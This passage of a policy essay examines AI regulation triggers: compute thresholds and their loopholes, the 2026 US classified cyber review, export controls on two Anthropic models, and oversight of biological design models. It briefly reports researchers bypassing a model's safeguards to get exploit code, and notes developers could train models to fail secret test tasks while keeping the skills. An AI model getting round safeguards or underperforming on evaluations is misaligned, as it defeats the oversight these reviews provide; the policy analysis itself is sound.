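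These figures weaken one argument against compute thresholds. In early 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers were relying on pretraining, the main training run, just as it seemed to be "hitting a wall". In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) reads OpenAI's figures as evidence that pretraining never hit a wall.

Whether these results support the thresholds depends on where the improvement came from. If OpenAI simply used far more compute, its new models are far above any threshold and the rules work as intended. If it found better methods, the same ability will soon be available below the threshold, perhaps sooner than the threefold rate implies. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a mixture in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied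 two years of accumulated research at once, and used the spare computing capacity it had built up. That would make the steep fall a one-off. This is plausible, but gw does not claim to know that it is right, and one company's results on its own code can't settle the matter.

### Distillation and enlarged models

A developer can also reduce the compute it needs by starting from an existing model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that distillation and related methods can reduce it by up to about a factor of ten. They were especially concerned about cases where the original "teacher" model is below the threshold, because neither Biden's order nor the AI Act made clear whether reuse would count in such cases.

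Pistillo and Villalobos propose adding the compute a model saves by reusing an existing one to its training total. A student model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^25, enough to pass the EU threshold. This would catch some capable models that now fall below the threshold. It would also catch many small, cheap models that companies distil for ordinary jobs, unless officials could work out the real saving in each case. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that current estimates of the saving come from experiments not designed to measure it.

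Another technique is *model expansion*, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this reduces training compute by 20% to 76%. A model that would have taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train from scratch could take as little as 7.2 × 10^24 and avoid the EU's presumption. With a 20% reduction, it would take 2.4 × 10^25 and still be covered.

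### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute. They argued that the scaling laws describe pretraining, that later fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that developers fine-tune too often for anyone to keep measuring it. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, because they found that general performance rises measurably, by about 2%, once fine-tuning reaches 14.4%.

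Yet Heim and Koessler also cited estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A model pretrained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one pretrained with 3 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. If the improvements added only 1% to its total compute, counting them would still leave the model well below the threshold.

Since then, companies have put much more effort into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A threshold based on pretraining alone would hardly distinguish the two. The EU's decision to count all the compute that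 goes into improving a model before release now looks better than Heim and Koessler's advice.

According to Epoch AI, the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change coincided with reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because companies had not aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. So a developer might greatly increase one dangerous ability without much change in a model's general scores or total training compute.

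### Compute spent after training

A model can also do better if its user spends more compute on each question, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. This is *inference* compute, and it does not appear in any training total. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for its value. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining:

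effective exponent = pretraining exponent + 0.7 × inference exponent

A model pretrained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference has an effective exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model pretrained with 10^27 FLOP. The factor of 0.7 is uncertain, and Ord cites work that puts it between 0.5 and 1. Even at 0.5, the model would match one pretrained at the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, with a hundredth of the pretraining compute.

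Two things limit this loophole. Many methods of using extra inference stop helping after a point, although OpenAI's o3 made use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Inference also costs money each time the model is used. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one using 10,000 times the compute costs $100. No company would pay that for each of a billion chatbot replies, but it would be cheap for someone who needs only one working attack. The loophole is therefore most serious for deliberate misuse, and much less so for harms that come from millions of people relying on a model.

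Lawmakers could add inference compute to the total, as Pistillo and Villalobos recommend, but that would change what the law regulates. Ord points out that current rules cover dangerous objects, whereas the new total would depend on how each person used the model. As a patch, Ord suggests also covering models above a lower threshold, such as 10^24 operations, if their developers trained them to benefit from heavy inference, but concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut.

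Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, instead examines ways to govern inference directly. Ansari assessed 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or restricting use. Fifteen rest on technology that commercial providers already run, but that helps only if the provider cooperates. None of the 20 was adequate against a state that runs the model itself, and someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on private hardware, where a provider's controls have little effect. Ansari concludes that training thresholds are still useful for picking out models to examine, but are not a system of governance on their own.

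### Capability tests and company size

The obvious alternative is to measure ability itself, as the US government's classified test of cyber skills does. Ability may come from a larger training run, from better methods or from later training, and the available measures differ in which of these they detect:

| Source of added ability | Training compute | Pretraining loss | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|
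| Larger main training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better algorithms or data | No | Yes | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Only its compute, if the rule counts it | No | Yes |
| More inference | No | No | Only if testers spend as much as users would |

Capability tests are the best way to pick out the models that matter, but they only detect dangers that testers have thought of. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects them as the main trigger because they fail to address unknown failure modes, and prefers compute thresholds that regulators can revise quickly. A compute threshold doesn't reveal unforeseen dangers either, but it brings every large model under review, including those with dangers nobody has thought to test for. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) treats capability tests and compute thresholds as complements, which seems right to me, and advises against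 using compute thresholds directly for high-stakes decisions.

Regulating companies, as Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, avoids much of the trouble with measuring models. Rules for a company over a spending threshold would apply to GPT-4o and o3 alike, and to any small model the company distils from them. There are also fewer companies than models to track. Epoch's 33 models come from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. The measure of company size matters, though, because one of the 12 is the oil company Aramco, whose model only just passes 10^25 FLOP. A test based on total revenue would rank Aramco among the largest companies, while a test based on AI spending probably would not.

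A company-based rule would handle the leading laboratories better than a compute threshold does, but it fails when a small organisation has a strong model. Small organisations can get such models through distillation, cheap fine-tuning and heavy inference on open-weight models, so lawmakers would need another trigger for everyone outside the leading laboratories.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use a different measure, perplexity, to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Companies could each adopt limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to pass a limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, suggested perplexity as the measure for a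 broader agreement on how far AI may exceed human ability.

Perplexity has an important advantage over compute because it falls whether a developer uses more chips, better algorithms or cleaner data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who thought it "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason. It would be harder to use as a legal trigger, because a developer can forecast perplexity but cannot know it until pretraining is under way, and companies would need a common test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's test text was its own code, which its competitors cannot see.

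Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes current models capable. According to Lorica, Anthropic feared that a limit on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. GPT-4o and o3 show how much ability a company could add to a model through reinforcement learning without changing its loss.

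According to Lorica, Anthropic also worries that companies would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train, and could then apply them all at once when the limit rose. If gw's account of OpenAI is correct, something like this has already happened by accident, when two years of stalled pretraining ended in the steepest fall in loss OpenAI has recorded.

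## Which models does the 2026 US pre-release review cover?

The US government reviews some AI models before their release. Since June 2026, the official criterion has been how good a model is at hacking. The government does not select models by compute or perplexity. The exact threshold is classified. The review's rules are unclassified, but the White House will not publish them, so outsiders know roughly what kind of model is covered but cannot tell whether a particular model is.

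### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to create classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning their skill at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, makes that decision after consulting other officials.

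In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help officials choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to those partners, so the public may wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

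The order also directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered frontier models, where appropriate, to defend their systems. So the government treats a covered model both as a possible threat and as a tool it wants defenders to have.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing AI models.

As the Congressional Research Service points out, the order does not define "covered frontier model". It doesn't specify which hacking skills count as "advanced", or whether evaluators should test a model with its safeguards switched on, which Biden's order and the EU both specified. It gives no starting point for the 30 days and doesn't specify what happens if the test results raise concerns. The NSA director sets the threshold, but the order doesn't specify who applies it to each model. It never mentions compute,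 biology or open weights.

The order also gives officials no way to bring in a developer who doesn't ask to take part. The Congressional Research Service lists this as a possible gap in coverage, along with overly narrow criteria and reviews that are too short.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Officials restricted two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, long before they had a definition of which models the review covers. Anthropic released both on 9 June, and they share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for defensive security work.

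Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company. Anthropic now needed an export licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the US and its own foreign employees. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, the letter relied partly on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everybody. It had ninety minutes to comply, according to Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government.

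The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the decision to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With their prompts, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tried, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If it is right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do, so its *marginal risk* (NTIA's term) was close to zero.

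Even so, there is a case for the government's caution. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, and Fable 5 is the same model with a set of filters. An official who learned that somebody had got past one filter within three days might reasonably have wondered what else would get through, even if this bypass was trivial. But that concern is about how well the safeguards work, which a benchmark of hacking ability does not measure. A test of the underlying model would presumably give Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same score.

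The decision also skipped the consultation that the order had called for ten days earlier for setting the threshold. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that issued the controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which returned to service the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) gives the terms from a letter by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if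 circumstances change.

Anthropic also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. A month before the voluntary framework was due, the company promised government testers expanded early access to models that advance the frontier "in areas relevant to national security", which covers more than hacking.

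### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While the Anthropic controls were still in force, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI complied and gave the model to about 20 companies on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved the companies, while OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that OpenAI had shared their participation with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI launched the model widely the next day.

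OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, did not cross the company's own cyber threshold, which it calls "Critical". In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. The government had not yet set its threshold. GPT-5.6 therefore came under review because officials asked, and what evidence they had is not public.

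Critics on the right and the left described this as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, made the same argument and called the June controls a "stark contradiction" of the order's promise not to require licences.

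I think the contradiction is more in spirit than in law. The disclaimer covers only the section on frontier models, and another section preserves agencies' existing powers, including export controls. OpenAI was presumably free to launch GPT-5.6 without permission. But Commerce had just shown that it could take a rival's models off the market in an evening, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree to requests.

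### The framework that few people have read

An official told reporters that the framework was complete by its 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The official acknowledged that parts of the framework were unclassified but said this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" them.

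Staff went through the text with industry on 4 August. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms among those present. Forlini was unsure whether the document was final or a draft. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), an article in the conservative Daily Signal, reports that Google also attended. Some of Mitchell's sources thought officials had given little guidance on how the review would work. Others thought this was because the framework would change with the technology.

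Mitchell found that officials told the companies they were exempting open-weight models for now and considering whether to include them. This is the clearest known statement of what the framework covers.

The exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify by risk alone. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within ninety minutes, but an order to switch off a model would not work once people had downloaded it. Review before release is therefore most useful for the models the framework leaves out. The best defence of the exemption is that open models usually trail closed ones. If agencies have already tested a closed model of similar ability and warned the owners of vulnerable systems, a later open model adds less new risk. Covering open models would also mostly delay American ones, because the best open-weight models come from China, whose developers have little reason to volunteer for an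 American review.

These arguments depend on the gap staying wide enough for defenders to use, and the government has not said whether it measures the gap. Nvidia, a leading US developer of open-weight models, was at the briefing, and its chief executive had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. This shows that Nvidia had access to officials, but not that it obtained the exemption. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that most other open-source developers missed the preview.

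Several people have tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a request in early August. Protect Democracy filed more requests on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Protect Democracy asked for the framework's wording, the participants, the legal authority and the criteria for choosing trusted partners, but expressly did not ask for the classified benchmark and threshold.

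*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the first response was 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. The two sides reached an agreement later that month. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an open question. In early November, the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to hand over the key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. By early December, there was no sign that the office had changed its position, and Congress had not passed the bills that would replace the framework with a public statute.

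### Secrecy and its critics

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer who knew the test tasks could avoid a month's delay by training a model to fail only those tasks while keeping its related skills. A foreign intelligence service could learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA worries about most. Published tests also leak into training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization more than ability.

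None of this applies to the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told the Daily Signal that there may be grounds to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The administration's defenders cite national security and say the framework is still changing. The second reason is weak, because agencies often publish rules and then amend them. Keeping the framework from the public also does little to stop companies from gaming it, since they have the strongest motive to do so and are allowed to read it.

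De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that security review before release is reasonable but argues that a developer should be able to predict, before training ends, whether it will face one. She points to export control as a precedent to follow. For decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as the key lengths of encryption products and the performance of computing hardware, while keeping its assessment methods classified. A company could measure its product against the thresholds and know whether it needed a licence.

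The comparison is fair but limited, because an engineer chooses a key length, while a developer can find out how well a model hacks only by training it, even if the threshold is public. De Mooy proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, followed by the classified tests.

Suppose that the secret threshold is 70 on some scale of hacking ability, and that ten new models score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60, 65, 72, 75, 80 and 90. If the government asked the developers of all models scoring above 58 to come forward, six would do so, two of them needlessly. The other four could release their models knowing they fell below the threshold, and a foreign government would learn only that the real threshold was somewhere above 58. This works only if the public scale tracks the classified one. A screen based on compute would miss capable models that took little compute to train.

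A published threshold would also give developers a basis for challenging decisions. De Mooy wants a written explanation of each decision and an appeal to another authority. The order provides neither, and by its terms it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. The EU's procedure lets a provider dispute its classification and requires the Commission to give reasons. Protect Democracy argues that courts cannot review action they cannot identify. In June, Anthropic had only verbal evidence of the problem when it shut down its models, and it restored them through negotiation.

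With no published standard, outsiders also cannot tell whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, but the center concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate.

### What a test of hacking leaves out

Biden's order listed help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons first among its examples of dangerous abilities. The 2026 order defines its category by cyber capability alone. Officials were also increasingly concerned that month that advanced models could help people develop biological weapons, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gizmodo.

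The omission of biology may matter little for the leading general-purpose models, since a model that gets better at hacking has usually got better at biology too. OpenAI reported gains in both for GPT-5.6 Sol. A cyber test would bring such a model under review, and testers with access could then examine its knowledge of pathogens if the developer let them. But a model trained mainly on genetic sequences and unable to write software would score nothing on the benchmark, so it could not become a covered frontier model under the order, even if it greatly helped someone design a virus.

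## Who reviews an AI model that designs biological agents?

Scientists now use AI models to design proteins and whole genomes. These models could fall under the definitions of either advanced AI models or risky pathogen research, but in late 2026 they mostly fall under neither. The AI rules cover large general-purpose models or models skilled at hacking, and the US pathogen policy regulates what scientists make in a laboratory, not what they design on a computer.

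Many of these models work much like chatbots but learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text. Researchers use them to develop drugs and vaccines. The worry is that someone could also use them to make a pathogen or toxin more dangerous.

### The 10^23 line

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report a model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" if its training used more than 10^23 operations. The threshold for other models was 10^26, a thousand times higher.

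The order does not explain why the thresholds differ, but biological models were much smaller than chatbots, so a threshold of 10^26 would have covered none of them. According to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, officials worried that people could use such tools to design new pathogens or evade the checks on DNA orders. The lower threshold also filled a gap in the order's main definition, which required broad training data and a wide range of uses and so excluded models trained only on proteins.

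Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, with data to January 2024, found that only xTrimoPGLM-100B was clearly above the threshold. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap Research had trained this 100-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of protein data. The usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives 6 × 10^23 operations, six times the threshold. Because the developers were Chinese, they probably did not have to report the model to the US government. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Compute for such models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year, so their successors could have crossed it within about a year.

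The word "primarily" left a gap in the reporting rule. Epoch AI points out that a general model trained with 10^25 operations typically sees about ten trillion tokens. The public databases hold roughly 7 billion protein sequences, which at an average of 200 tokens each would come to 1.4 trillion tokens, or 14% of the training data. A company could have trained such a model on all of them and reported nothing, because the data were not primarily biological and the training used fewer than 10^26 operations.

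The duty also fell on companies, but universities produce the vast majority of the biological AI models that developers document publicly, according to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a later survey of 1,196 models.

Nothing replaced the order's 10^23 FLOP threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule used only the 10^26 threshold, according to Akin's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, and the order ended in January 2025. A month later the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, released Evo 2, a model trained on genomes. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* gives Evo 2's training compute as 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 22 times the 10^23 threshold.

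### Why today's AI rules miss these models

Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained with about 1/44 of the compute at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act begin to cover a model. The federal pre-release review tests hacking ability, which Evo 2 does not have.

The EU category excludes them for a different reason. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines a protein model that can fill in missing parts of a protein's sequence, structure or function. ESM3 does not work with human language, so it fails the Commission's indicative test for a general-purpose model. The AI Act's criteria for designating a model mention biological sequences, and its preamble lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks. But the Commission can apply those criteria only to a model that is already general-purpose.

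Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission interpret "generality" to include versatility within one field, and then designate ESM3. The Commission could also rewrite its guidelines without anyone's approval, since they are not binding. Designation would still be hard to justify, because ESM3 would be compared with the most advanced general-purpose models, and it leads only among protein models. Their third remedy, amending the act so that models that aren't general-purpose can be designated, would be slower but more straightforward.

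Their paper also seems to give the wrong training compute for the smallest version of ESM3, the one anyone can download. It lists 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, but with 1.4 billion parameters and 771 billion tokens, the formula gives only 6.5 × 10^21. The developers would have had to run through the data about 15 times to reach even 10^23. The figure fits the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters and is available only through the company's servers. If so, the old US threshold would have covered the version with safety filters but not the downloadable one, which lacks that control.

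General chatbots are a partial exception because the state laws cover the largest of them, which can now operate biological tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models use protein-design software, found that leading models matched or exceeded human experts on reasoning and interpretation tasks. A developer covered by SB 53 may therefore have to manage the risk of its chatbot running a design tool, even though the tool's own developer has no obligations to the state.

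### Computational work in the pathogen rules

The 2024 US policy on pathogen research left out computational ("in silico") work. The U.S. Government only encouraged universities to oversee projects that might produce models "directly enabling the design" of a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a new biological agent. In its guidance for putting the policy into practice, the government gave the example of tools that predict which changes would make such a pathogen more virulent, more transmissible or better at escaping immunity. It suggested that researchers assess how others could misuse these tools, then consider whether to publish them in full, in part or not at all.

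Some institutions took up the suggestion. Van Andel Institute's *Dual Use Research of Concern* (2025), which took effect that January, includes a procedure for purely computational projects, although no federal rule required one.

The July 2026 policy applies to proposals to create or modify a biological agent that a computer helped to design, if the agent would meet the definition of dangerous or potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. But the U.S. government states that "purely computational" research, including the use of models to design novel agents, is not prohibited unless it involves an entity of concern. A team in Boston could use federal money to design an enhanced virus on a computer, and would come under the policy once it proposed to make the virus. If the team had a partner at a listed foreign institution, it could lose its funding at the design stage.

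This boundary fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which includes bioinformatics in its definition of "life sciences research" and lists information hazards among the harmful consequences. A dangerous design is clearly hazardous information, yet the ban does not cover research that produces only such designs. The policy is far stricter about experiments than the 2024 rules it replaced, but it is somewhat laxer about models and does not repeat the earlier advice on computational work.

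For now, the White House plans to have an interagency group, convened by OSTP, "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet. The policy sets no deadline for the group and no power to review a particular model, although Nextgov described the group as a new oversight body that would review the technology.

### Reviewing the data

Several proposals would drop compute as the trigger for reviewing biological models. Epoch AI's later survey supports this, since it found that progress in the field depends more on the supply of good data than on compute. Epoch AI also reports that specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, use about a tenth of the compute of the top protein language models.

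Bloomfield and colleagues would instead control the data from which a model could learn dangerous abilities. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels:

| Level | What a model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; no restrictions |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or avoid detection |
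| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people transmissible, virulent or resistant to immunity and treatment |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than their natural forms |

For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure facility and receive only checked results. According to *Bioinfohazards*, a podcast page from The Cognitive Revolution, the scheme would restrict about 1% of biological data.

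ESM3 and Evo 2 both did worse on tasks involving viruses when their developers left certain viral sequences out of the training data. But when some of the researchers who proposed the scheme trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, its predictions about such viruses improved. A developer's decision to omit data therefore protects little if anyone can download both the model and the missing data. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that officials should control new data before release, which would also make it safer to publish models openly.

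They want the scheme's definitions to be clear and narrow, but each restricted level covers data "reasonably anticipated to enable" a model to learn something, wording close to a phrase that HHS never explained in its 2017 framework. They expect later technical documents to turn this wording into objective categories. They also concede that some models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the upper levels are meant to protect. The levels restrict the wrong data if models can learn enough from ordinary sequences.

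*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, more than 100 researchers endorsed a call to prevent harmful uses of these systems. Biden's order had already called for Federal Register guidelines on security reviews of federal data that could help people develop weapons.

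Restricting access to data could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines this risk for the scheme. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but the data may be most valuable in the days before they do.

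### Reviewing the tool or the DNA order

A rule could also depend on a tool's purpose, as the 2024 guidance did when it singled out software that predicts more dangerous variants. A developer can easily state a tool's purpose, but that purpose can change. AlphaFold 2 was built to predict protein structures, and researchers later adapted it to predict the effects of mutations. A test of ability, such as ABLE, would catch a general protein model that turned out to be good at something its makers never intended. However, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, notes that no standard capability thresholds exist.

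Once reviewers have found a risky tool, someone has to control access to it. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes software based on recommendations from the nonprofit NTI, such as matching access to the tool's risk and the user's verified legitimacy. The software can accept a check on the user's credentials, but no authority yet provides one. Controlled access also requires the developer to keep the model on its own servers. In Epoch AI's survey, developers had released the weights of about 23% of the models, and only 3.8% were available solely through a controlled connection.

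Reviewing base models would be less work than reviewing every tool. About one in five models in the survey had been adapted from an existing one, and 58 of those came from a single family, ESM-2. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security thinks the Commerce Department's AI centre should test some biological models, but that very few would currently need it.

The last point of control is the order for synthetic DNA. Most people need to buy DNA before they can make what a model has designed, so a supplier that checks the sequence and the customer can stop a dangerous project whichever model produced the design. Biden's executive order directed agencies to require the scientists they fund to use suppliers that screen orders. In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Screening doesn't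 restrict research use of the models, but CSET warned that design tools might produce sequences that the checks fail to recognise. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), makes separate recommendations for data, tools and DNA synthesis. This seems sensible because each control has a known way round it.

### The case for leaving the models alone

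Many scientists doubt that the models need review. The National Academies' *Context on In Silico Research and Biosecurity* (2025) describes an April 2025 workshop at which Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology argued that designs on a computer are only hypotheses, and become a worry when somebody turns them into physical agents. Stuart added that AI tools could not design something as complex as a highly transmissible virus because the necessary data did not exist. The workshop's co-chair, Alex John London, placed most computational biology at the low end of concern.

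Restrictions also have drawbacks. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said gaps in knowledge about the H5N1 flu now circulating in birds and cows are partly due to the difficulty of studying it. Computational biologists also depend on shared code. One speaker said 98% of published studies share their code, though Epoch AI found open code for only 58% of the models it surveyed.

The replies have become stronger since then but are not conclusive. Qureshi and colleagues judged that ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps between wanting to carry out a biological attack and doing so. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that nobody has measured the effect. They also cite Peppin and colleagues, who concluded in 2025 that current biological tools were unlikely to add much real-world risk. ABLE supplies measurements, and its results suggest users now need less expertise to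 operate design tools. But it tests work on a computer, so it does not address Stuart's point about the laboratory.

A better reply is that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. If a later version becomes dangerous, review at the laboratory stage will cover only scientists who apply for federal money, and DNA screening will have to stop everyone else.

Stuart favoured "if-then" rules, under which a specified ability would trigger a specified response. For example, if a model could design a novel pathogen with high fidelity, experts would review it before publication. Such rules depend on developers testing for the ability, but only 2.3% of the models in Epoch AI's survey had any reported risk-related test, and most of those were leading chatbots.

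## When is the classification made, and by whom?

Funders judge a pathogen experiment before researchers carry it out (*ex ante* review), while evaluators judge an AI model's abilities after its developer has trained it (*ex post* review). The timing affects how much reviewers can know and how much harm they can still prevent.

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, each with a 5% chance of producing a dangerous virus, and nothing in the paperwork shows which ones will. The funder can refuse all 100 and lose about 95 harmless studies, or pay for all 100 and expect five dangerous viruses. If reviewers wait for the results, tests on the viruses might identify four of the five. But by then all five exist, and a laboratory accident could release any of them.

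Delaying classification is less risky for AI models than for pathogen research. A dangerous model on its developer's servers can do harm if someone steals it or staff use it carelessly, but most misuse requires outsiders to have access. So the case for reviewing models after they are built depends on developers keeping an untested model secure and not relying on it much themselves.

### One timeline for experiments and models

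The table compares the July 2026 pathogen policy with three sets of AI rules. Some of the EU entries come from a voluntary code of practice for developers.

| Stage | US pathogen policy | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | US pre-release review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal or training plan | Scientist, university and funder classify the project; funder can refuse money | Developer estimates compute and notifies the Commission; needs no approval | Developer is covered once it starts a large enough training run; needs no approval | Developer may ask whether a model is covered |
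| Work under way | Scientist keeps checking, and halts if the category changes | Developer tracks compute and, under the code, runs tests at set points | No further classification | Developer may still ask |
| Result | Scientist halts and reports within 24 hours if the work may fall under the ban | Under the code, developer assesses the risks in full before release | Large developer follows its own published framework | Developer may offer the model for testing |
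| Internal use | University committee rechecks reviewed projects every year | Coverage disputed | Large developer sends regular risk summaries to the state | No rule |
| Release or publication | Funding terms may limit disclosure; journals may add checks | Developer reports to the AI Office; Commission can order a recall | Developer publishes a report; officials cannot block release | Government gets up to 30 days' access; the order gives it no power to refuse |

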